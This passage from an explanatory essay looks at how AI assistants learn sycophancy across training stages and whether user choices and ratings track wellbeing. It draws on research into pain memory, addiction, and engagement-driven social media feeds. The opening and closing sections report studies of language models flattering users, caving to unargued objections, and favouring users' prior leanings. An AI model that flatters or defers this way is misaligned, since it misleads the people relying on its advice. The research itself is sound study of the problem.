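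The 59% combines thousands of different conversations, and a model can learn to agree in some and disagree in others. Training on HH-RLHF therefore wouldn't necessarily make an assistant flatter people 98% of the time.

### Flattery from earlier stages of training

Between learning to continue text and training on ratings, a model usually learns to imitate examples of good answers. If it already flatters people before the training on ratings begins, the ratings can't be the main cause of the flattery.

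*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophancy across training stages in three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage. Every version took three tests of sycophancy, which made nine comparisons. After learning to imitate examples, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

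In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models, distinguishing being swayed by a claim in the question from backing down in conversation. Models trained only to continue text were already swayed by claims, and more by a professor's than by those of someone who is usually wrong. But they mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with later training backed down more often than the model it came from.

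This seems to conflict with one of Yang and colleagues' tests, in which models trained only on text very often gave up correct answers. But Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and an objection without any argument, while Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations. A model may keep its answer after a bare objection but change it after a convincing-looking argument.

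These results are strong evidence against blaming sycophancy on ratings alone. They don't show that training on ratings is safe, because the models were small and their developers didn't train them on clicks from hundreds of millions of users. People's approval can also affect the earlier stages. OpenAI says its example answers come from humans or existing models. If an existing model already tends to flatter, a new one can learn to do the same by imitating it.

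### Other training signals and unhappy customers

Developers can add signals that reward accuracy or penalise agreement with false claims, but signals that don't come from users can reward flattery too. Many developers have one language model grade another's answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose criteria that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, then trained a small model with graders that either emphasised or played down each one. Emphasising these criteria raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Criteria chosen at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

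Users may also object to flattery and go elsewhere. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and charitable giving, in some cases after talking to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could easily be due to chance.

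This suggests that companies wouldn't gain much by making their assistants more flattering, but it doesn't show that people would like them to be less flattering. Even the ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as people like. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who were discussing conflicts from their own lives, gave higher ratings to the version that took their side.

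Concern for reputation works best at discouraging flattery that people notice. The GPT-4o update was so effusive that OpenAI withdrew it within days. If Daniel's assistant had agreed with him a little too often for twenty years, he might never have had a reason to complain or switch to a competitor.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Newer models have improved on questions with a known answer. The best of them are much less likely than GPT-4 was to accept a wrong answer because a supposed authority endorses it. There is no clear sign of improvement on advice and opinions.

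Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and compared the replies by the models' release dates. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. This imbalance has grown slightly since 2024, but the increase is small enough to be chance. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

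Vladimir Gubailovsky, writing in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of weaknesses that researchers had identified in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

Results like these depend heavily on the test. Of the models tested, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic in SycEval, which tests whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model protects people's self-image. A company could improve its model on one of these measures while the model got worse on the other.

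Personal information can also make a model more agreeable than it appears in a standard test. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An assistant that remembers years of conversations has much more information about the user than a short description provides, although it could also use that information to notice when someone is repeating a mistake.

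Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. In a passage on Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic reports that its own automatic classifier found sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An assistant usually hears only one side of a quarrel like Daniel's, and there is no known correct answer to check its advice against.

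## Whether people's choices and ratings show how their lives are going

Daniel keeps choosing to talk to his flattering assistant, and he gives it top ratings. A developer could use both facts to judge whether the assistant is doing Daniel any good. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust this kind of evidence.

### Why economists trust choices

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. By this reasoning, someone who would give up a social media account for $20 a month, but not for $10, apparently gets a benefit worth between $10 and $20 a month from it.

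Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe two standard arguments for relying on choices. One is that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. The other is that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever gives them the most of it. Choices also have a practical advantage over surveys, since people have to give up one thing to choose another but don't have to give up anything to tick a box.

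Bentham used "utility" for pleasure and pain, but modern economists use it for the weight an option has in someone's decisions. Kahneman and colleagues call Bentham's kind experienced utility and the modern kind decision utility. To show how the two can differ, they imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is equally willing to use either. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

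Kahneman and colleagues also argue that pleasure can be measured even though it is private. How loud a noise seems is just as private, yet psychologists measure it by asking people, and their answers rise with the sound's physical intensity in much the same way from person to person.

### Adding up the moments

Experienced utility starts from how good or bad a person feels at each moment, with 0 for feeling neither good nor bad. The total for an episode is the sum of those feelings over time:

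total experienced utility = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the feeling at time t, so an hour at 4 is worth the same as two hours at 2. Kahneman and colleagues show that adding up in this way follows from a few assumptions:

- Attaching a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its total.
- Feeling better at some moment never lowers the total.
- If you replace part of an episode with a part that has a higher total, the whole episode gets better.

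(Strictly, these assumptions allow the scores to be rescaled before adding, so an hour at 6 might count for more than three hours at 2.)

It follows that a life that begins in misery and ends in joy has the same total as one with the same feelings in reverse order. Many people think the improving life is better. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that hope and dread already affect how each moment feels, so two real lives like these wouldn't contain the same feelings. Someone who still prefers the improving life must think that something besides the sum of feelings matters. Kahneman and colleagues allow for that, since they offer their measure only for cases where we have already decided that experience is relevant.

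Memory works differently. When people look back on a short episode, their verdict is usually close to the average of its most intense moment and its end, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. How long the episode lasted makes little difference. Suppose Daniel spends two evenings with his assistant and we know how he felt in each hour, on a scale from −10 to 10:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total | Average of peak and end |
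|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 7 |

Daniel gets more enjoyment from Monday evening, but he will remember Tuesday evening more fondly. If he rates each evening before bed, an AI trained on his ratings will favour evenings like Tuesday's.

### Cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people would choose extra pain because of how they remembered it. In the short trial, 32 male students each held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the researchers secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. They varied which trial came first, and afterwards asked each student which one he would rather repeat.

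Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and half a minute more. The students had turned a dial to show their discomfort during the trials. For 21 of them, discomfort fell noticeably during the extra half minute, and 17 of those 21 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

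Kahneman and colleagues think the students chose the long trial by mistake, rather than accepting extra pain to get a nicer memory. On average, the students rated the long trial as causing *less* discomfort overall, which was false, and none mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Fifteen either thought the long trial was the shorter one or noticed no difference, but students who judged the lengths correctly weren't much less likely to choose it. In other experiments, researchers described a long and a short trial side by side, and almost everyone preferred the short one. People seem to know that less pain is better, but they don't apply this knowledge when comparing two memories.

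### Colonoscopies

The same pattern appeared in a study at a Toronto hospital, where patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Their later ratings of the whole procedure correlated at 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst and final moments, but at only 0.03 with the procedure's length, even though procedures ranged from 4 minutes to more than an hour.

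*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then reported a randomized trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for up to three minutes before taking it out, so that the procedure ended with milder discomfort. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. They also remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9 for the others.

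This had at most a small effect on whether patients came back for another colonoscopy. Over about five years, 53% of those who had the longer ending did, compared with 48% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

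The trial also suggests that people remember the average intensity of pain fairly accurately. Patients' ratings afterwards had a correlation of 0.56 with their average pain during the procedure, higher than with either the worst moment or the ending alone, but only 0.10 with the procedure's length. (Most patients had taken sedatives, which can blur memory, but length mattered no more to the ratings of those who hadn't.) So a rating may be a reasonable guide to how intense an experience was but a poor guide to how long it lasted, which would make ratings less useful for judging products whose main drawback is the time they take up.

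Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a procedure if this adds pain but makes patients judge it less bad. One good reason would be that patients who remember the procedure as less bad return for tests that could save their lives. An AI assistant that ends a dull hour with a warm goodbye may also get a better rating, but the user gets no comparable benefit.

These experiments give hedonists a reason to be careful with Daniel's regret at fifty. If he says that his years with the assistant felt bad, one bitter year at the end may be making him remember the other nineteen as worse than they felt. But he mainly regrets losing touch with his brother and never opening his restaurant. Both are true however the years felt, so the peak-end rule gives no reason to doubt them. Applying the rule to decades is also a guess, since the experiments used short episodes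 that were entirely pleasant or entirely unpleasant, and participants only had to sit through them.

### Wanting and liking

In the cold-water experiment, people chose what they wrongly remembered as less unpleasant. Brain research suggests that people and animals can also pursue things without expecting to enjoy them. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish "wanting", a pull towards a reward that is often triggered by a reminder of it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. They argue that the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but not liking.

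Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats never ate voluntarily, but when researchers put a sweet liquid in their mouths, they licked their lips just as healthy rats do. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without any sign that they enjoyed it more. Researchers also got rats to keep returning to a rod that gave them electric shocks, by stimulating a connected part of the brain whenever the rats came near the rod. The rats climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still seemed to hurt.

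Parkinson's disease reduces dopamine. Patients who have become apathetic about food still rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as anyone else. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or use the internet.

If Robinson and Berridge are right, a system that developers train to bring people back will learn to produce wanting, whether or not it also produces liking. Berridge argues in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the brain's circuits for liking are small and fragile compared with those for wanting, which may be why intense desires are more common than intense pleasures. If so, it may also be easier for a product to increase wanting than liking. One way to increase wanting is to make rewards unpredictable. Rats find a signal more attractive if food follows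 it half the time than if food always does, so an assistant that is occasionally delightful might attract some people more than one that is reliably good.

For a typical user, returning to a product is probably still some evidence of enjoying it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* holds that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions mostly involve addiction or artificial interference with dopamine. Robinson and Berridge themselves think that only some people are vulnerable, and that most people who try heroin don't become addicted. But they now suspect that a similar process can develop without drugs in some people who gamble or binge-eat. Returning to a product is the weakest evidence of enjoyment for people who use it compulsively, and they may account for a large share of the hours that a company counts as engagement.

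The research also bears on Parfit's example of an addictive drug. Heathwood doubts that anyone could satisfy a strong craving and get no pleasure from it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and said that both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. They seem to have pursued the drug without getting pleasure from it. But they also denied preferring cocaine, so a desire-satisfaction theorist could say that whatever made them press the button wasn't the kind of desire whose satisfaction makes a life go better.

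### When people choose something other than happiness

Suppose you can take a job that pays $80,000 and lets you sleep seven and a half hours a night, or one that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves you only six. Which would give you a happier life, and which would you choose? In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put questions like these to about 2,700 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University.

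On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The exceptions mostly went in one direction. When the choice was between a job with more money and one with more sleep, 12% of the Denver patients thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the reverse. In every scenario where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than thought it would make them happier.

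Students' choices matched their expected happiness most closely in trivial decisions. Offered an apple or an orange, 95% of those who expected any difference chose the fruit they thought would make them happier. But when choosing between following a passion and taking a more practical career, 35% expected to be happier following the passion and chose the practical career anyway. Choices are therefore a less reliable guide to expected happiness in major life decisions.

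Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of what they chose. A one-point rise on its seven-point scale was associated with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale. The next best predictors were a sense of purpose (0.12), control over one's life and the happiness of one's family (0.08 each), and social status (0.06).

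A hedonist could say that people who choose against their own happiness are making a mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues think people do this because they give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. But only 7% of the students said that any such choice they made was a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret one. Many explained that they were giving up some happiness for their families or for a long-term goal. We would expect these answers if people value other things besides happiness, though a student who was wrong about what matters would be unlikely to report it.

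Some students also compared societies with and without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Some chose the freer society even though they expected to be happier in the other one, and fewer did the opposite. So at least some people would turn down a more contented society for the sake of something else, and a desire for higher salaries can't easily explain that choice.

All these choices were hypothetical, and people only predicted their happiness. Such predictions can be poor even about small things. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people couldn't foresee how their liking for an ice cream or a piece of music would change over a week of repeatedly eating or hearing it. Real choices may therefore match real happiness less than 83% of the time.

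### Keeping the choices and dropping the errors

Economists who accept that people make mistakes disagree about what to use instead of raw choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose the method closest to tradition. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Priya cancels on friends when she is tired. On Sunday she chooses Thursday's dinner over an evening of videos, but on Thursday she chooses the videos. Because she sometimes picks each over the other, the method doesn't rank them. If she never chooses to work late when dinner or videos are an option, both rank above working late. Under fairly weak assumptions, these rankings never form a loop, and no other rule that always respects choice can rank more options.

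An analyst can discard choices that involve an identifiable error. Priya had forgotten that Thursday was her friend's last night before moving abroad. If we drop Thursday's choice, her remaining choices favour dinner. We would also drop any toaster choices the amnesiac made before the one that shocks him had a warning label. Tiredness is a harder case, because it might distort Priya's judgement or be a perfectly good reason to stay in.

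Under this method, an AI developer would offer people the same choice under different conditions. The developer could test whether they still want the next video if they decide at noon instead of midnight, if it doesn't start automatically, or if they first see how long they have been watching. A preference that stays the same in all these conditions is better evidence than a click. But Ines would probably pick her composing games every time, and nobody has lied to her, so the games would count as better for her than the cello. If what she chose at twelve also counted, the method would not settle which is better for her.

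### Doubting that there is a true preference to find

Sugden would object if a developer treated what Priya wants on Sunday, when she is rested, as what she really wants, since he doubts that people have a true preference underneath their conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel partly avoid this objection because they leave conflicting choices unranked instead of guessing at a hidden preference. The objection still applies when an analyst discards a choice for a reason less clear than a factual mistake.

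A developer who agreed with Sugden would stop estimating what Priya really wants and measure what she can do. The developer would check whether she can switch off automatic playback in one step, whether she can move to another assistant and take her records with her, and whether she can set a rule on Sunday that holds her to Thursday's dinner, if she wants one. These things are easier to check than anyone's true preferences, and a company can't improve its score by making people crave its product. But like any account based only on options, this would miss how the assistant had influenced Daniel.

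### Asking people how they feel

The remaining approach is to measure wellbeing directly. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered basing economic decisions on people's experiences instead of their preferences, because people underestimate how much they will get used to changes and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. One way to measure experiences is the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. Another is to ask people at random moments how they feel.

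A developer could do this with a random sample of users, asking at times unrelated to when they use the product. The study would be more useful if the developer also turned a feature off for a random half of them and kept asking for months. The results wouldn't depend on how pleasantly a conversation ended, and they would include the dull hours that people forget. They could show that Daniel's evenings were making the rest of his week worse. Like the surveys of flourishing, the study would find nothing wrong with Tomas. If the developer then trained the system to get higher answers, those answers would become one more approval signal.

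Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) that equating welfare with wellbeing raises serious conceptual difficulties, and he prefers to define welfare by choice. One difficulty is deciding what a wellbeing survey should ask about. Some students in Benjamin's study would give up a happier life for purpose, control or their family's happiness. A mood score leaves these out, but a survey that includes them needs some way to weigh them against mood.

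Benjamin and colleagues suggest using people's own choices to weight the different parts of their lives. A developer would ask users about several parts, then weight each one by what they give up for it. This respects people's priorities without assuming that every click expresses them. It works best while those priorities are still their own, since people who grew up with software like Ines's might give achievement almost no weight.

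## What engagement-driven social media has done to wellbeing

Social media is the largest test so far of what happens when companies tune a system to people's reactions. It had about 5.24 billion active users in late 2025, and a typical user spent more than two hours a day on it (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, *Product market traps in social media*, 2026). Researchers have asked users whether they want the posts they get, and have paid thousands of people to stay off a platform for weeks.

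### How a feed decides what comes first

When Priya opens an app, the platform has far more posts than she could read. For each one, a program predicts how likely she is to react in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting, watching a video and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

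A simple way to combine the predictions is to give each kind of engagement a weight and add them up:

score of a post = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all kinds of engagement

Suppose Priya's friend, who has moved abroad, posts a photo of her new flat, and a stranger posts an insult about people who vote the way Priya does. With invented weights and probabilities, the scores might look like this:

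| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Long pause (weight 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Stranger's insult | 2% | 6% | 8% | 1.02 |

Priya is ten times as likely to like the photo, but the insult goes to the top of her feed. The program counts an angry reply as much as a delighted one, so if she replies angrily, it has one more example of her replying to this sort of post and will probably predict a higher chance that she replies to the next one.

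### What Twitter's ranking amplified

To study the effects of this kind of ranking, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown each person, along with the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. The newest posts provided a baseline, since an angry feed might just mean that someone follows angry people.

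Posts in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the unranked feed by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation here measures how much posts in the unranked feed ordinarily vary.) For political posts, the difference was 0.75. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and people felt somewhat worse about those opponents after reading it.

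Milli and colleagues found that readers felt angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier with the ranked feed. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations and happiness by only 0.12. The team had predicted more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because platforms test their feeds partly on whether people come back, and the team assumed that good feelings would bring people back.

The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see posts like these. Overall, people liked posts in the ranked feed very slightly more than those in the unranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked feed's political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent would not have seen that people liked its political posts less. Engagement did differ from what people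 said they wanted, but the gap was fairly narrow, since it didn't extend to posts in general.

The study measured feelings at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. Those feelings may also fade. Other researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents.

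In a later study, Ziv Epstein and colleagues gave 715 X users a questionnaire covering 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in two of each user's feeds on the same values, one from accounts the user followed and one chosen by X's algorithm. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that posts at odds with a person's values were more likely to get into the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with things they disagree with.

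This fits Milli's results but measures something slightly different. A post can conflict with someone's values without being unwelcome. For example, a person who values kindness may still want to read an unkind argument about a new tax. Milli asked more directly whether people wanted to see such posts.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

These studies compare one feed with another. They don't show whether people would be better off without the platform. The usual economic test is to see how much money someone would need to give it up, and Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, show how that test can go wrong. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok or Instagram, in three steps:

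1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on? On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users $47.
2. How much would you need if the researchers were also offering money to all the other participating students at your university to deactivate theirs? The averages fell to $39 and $37, since a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it.
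3. What if *all* participating students, including you, deactivated together? Now the average user didn't need any payment. TikTok users would pay $24 for this to happen, and Instagram users would pay $6.

(In Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, the TikTok figures were $59 and $28.)

The students had a reason to answer honestly. In the first step, for example, the researchers would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to people whose answers implied they would accept it. Someone who asked for $200 but would have accepted $40 risked missing an offer they wanted. The researchers also told the students that they would carry out the joint deactivation if two thirds of the students at their university signed up.

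It may seem contradictory to demand $55 to leave something you would pay $24 to abolish. The answers make sense if other people's use of TikTok makes life worse for anyone who isn't on it. In the notation that Bursztyn and colleagues use, u(1, X) is how well off a person is if they use the product while a share X of other people do, and u(0, X) is how well off they are if they stay away. If the product is free, there are two ways to value it:

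value of using it = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The average TikTok user would pay $24 a month for a world in which nobody uses the app, but would need to be paid $55 a month to quit alone. If that world counts as $0, then using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24, and being the only one without it must be worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. A sensible person therefore keeps the app. Economists who looked only at that choice would record a benefit of $55 a month, even though the user is $24 a month worse off than if nobody used TikTok.

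Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Like the hundred dancers who each ended up at home, the students can all choose sensibly and still get something they would rather not have, without anyone being addicted or mistaken. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished their whole network would leave, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users.

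The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which people mostly use on their own, and found no trap. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. So the results for TikTok and Instagram probably aren't due to how the questions were asked or a general dislike of technology.

The results are less clear than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, and the average is negative because people who dislike Instagram's presence feel more strongly than those who are glad of it. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for a joint break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps some people would like a month off with their friends but would want the app back afterwards. Many people had also left the study before this point. Of those who began the surveys, 57% in the TikTok study and 46% in the Instagram study agreed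 to take part in the deactivation, and they may have been unusually keen to get away from their phones.

In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of the joint deactivation at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. This is evidence against another possible objection, that the students answered carelessly because they never believed the deactivation would happen.

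The ranking of posts isn't to blame for all of this. In a survey for the 2023 draft, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without those brands, and no ranking algorithm is involved in owning a handbag. A product can trap people simply by making life worse for those who don't have it. But companies can make that problem worse. iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone, and a feed could likewise give prominence to what a user's friends did without them.

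### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The price people put on something shows how much they want it, which may not match how it makes them feel. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how deactivation affects mood, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

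Researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. They offered the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would know the study was about deactivation. After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into one index.

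The people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than those who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041.

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the middle of the group to just above 52% of it. The average psychological treatment in a review that Allcott and colleagues cite improved people's emotional state by 0.27, more than four times as much. In their own sample, Republicans scored 0.48 higher than Democrats after adjusting for other differences. Young people's emotional state, measured on a different index, worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022, and effects like these, even added together, could not account for most of that decline.

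The Instagram result is also uncertain. On its own, it would count as statistically significant (p = 0.016). But the experiment measured 61 main and secondary outcomes, most of them political, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. After the researchers adjusted for this, the Instagram p-value rose to 0.14, above the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance. The Facebook result stayed well below that threshold.

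Both numbers could understate what social media does to people. Most of the time people saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other phone apps. So the experiment mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and we don't know what would have happened if people had gone outside. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If one user in twenty had improved by 1.2 standard deviations and the rest hadn't changed, the average improvement would have been 0.06. Allcott and colleagues found that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25 and the Facebook effect from people over 35, but they hadn't planned those comparisons.

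The numbers could also be too high. Participants knew what the experiment was about, and some may have said they felt better because they thought they ought to. Leaving may also be pleasant only in the weeks before an election, although people who followed politics closely didn't benefit more than others.

The mood results partly conflict with the idea of a trap. Bursztyn's students wanted $47 to leave Instagram for a month by themselves, as if they expected to be miserable. The people in Allcott's experiment did leave more or less by themselves, and they felt slightly better, if anything. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ in age and the studies were three years apart. Still, the students may have overestimated how much they would miss, as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge. If so, some people could escape the trap just by trying a month away. Or the students may have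 cared about things that a mood survey doesn't measure, such as knowing about a party. This is another case in which decision utility and experienced utility can differ, and a hedonist would trust the mood survey while a desire-satisfaction theorist would give more weight to the $47.

Neither experiment removed a platform from everyone's life, which is what people caught in a trap want. The closest test is Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found made students' mental health worse. But Facebook had no news feed at the time, as Allcott and colleagues point out, so the harm didn't come from a program choosing posts to keep students reading.

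### Using it more than one wants to

Social media can trap even people who have perfect self-control, but many people also use it more than they mean to. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of it had been habit. Use also fell substantially when the researchers let people limit their own future screen time. People with no self-control problem would have little reason to set such limits.

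Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that digital addiction, meaning habit and weak self-control, accounts for about a third of social media use, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that is about 40 minutes. The estimate depends on an economic model of how habits form, so it is less certain than the finding that people choose limits on their use when they can.

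The two problems need different remedies. Someone who keeps scrolling past midnight might be helped by a limit they set earlier in the day. A student who is on Instagram because all her friends are needs them to leave too, because limiting only her own use wouldn't help and might leave her feeling more excluded.

### The Los Angeles verdict and the settlements

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. Kaley, as the court called her, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which owns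 Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed that never ends. These features make it easy to keep using an app without deciding to, so the case is closer to the evidence on self-control than to Milli's evidence on which posts a feed shows.

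The trial judge refused in June to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July, and YouTube followed within a week (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." YouTube argued at the trial that it isn't social media.

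Since then the companies have mostly settled. In August, a week after a federal trial began in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. On Friday, October 30, Meta also settled with a plaintiff during jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled the following Monday, which ended the trial before it had properly started (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

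The Los Angeles verdict is consistent with Allcott's small averages. The jury had to decide whether two companies' negligence had harmed one person, which could be true even if the average user was unharmed. The verdict therefore isn't evidence that most users are worse off. The settlements are weaker evidence still, since a company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial or to keep its chief executive from having to testify.

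The changes Meta accepted are a better guide than the money to what regulators think went wrong. Under the proposed settlement with the states, Meta would cap children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop sending them notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limit features that invite comparison, such as like counts. A cap for every child may also reduce the pressure to stay online. If one family limits Instagram to an hour, their daughter misses whatever her friends do there in the second hour, but if everyone has the same limit, she misses less.

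### From feeds to AI assistants

Angry posts do well in a feed because people respond to them. Training an assistant on ratings is more likely to reward agreement, since few people give top ratings to a response that argues with them. Milli and colleagues tested a similar shift from engagement to approval in a social media feed. They took the roughly twenty posts that each person had judged and re-ranked them by whether the person wanted to see posts like them. The new feed was less angry and made people happier. But most of the drop in partisan posts came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

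So asking people what they want, instead of watching what they do, replaced some of the outrage with agreement. The test used only twenty posts per person, and a version that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided most of the problem. Even so, the result resembles what happened when OpenAI added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training. Developers who train on ratings instead of engagement, because of what engagement did to social media, may build an assistant like Daniel's.

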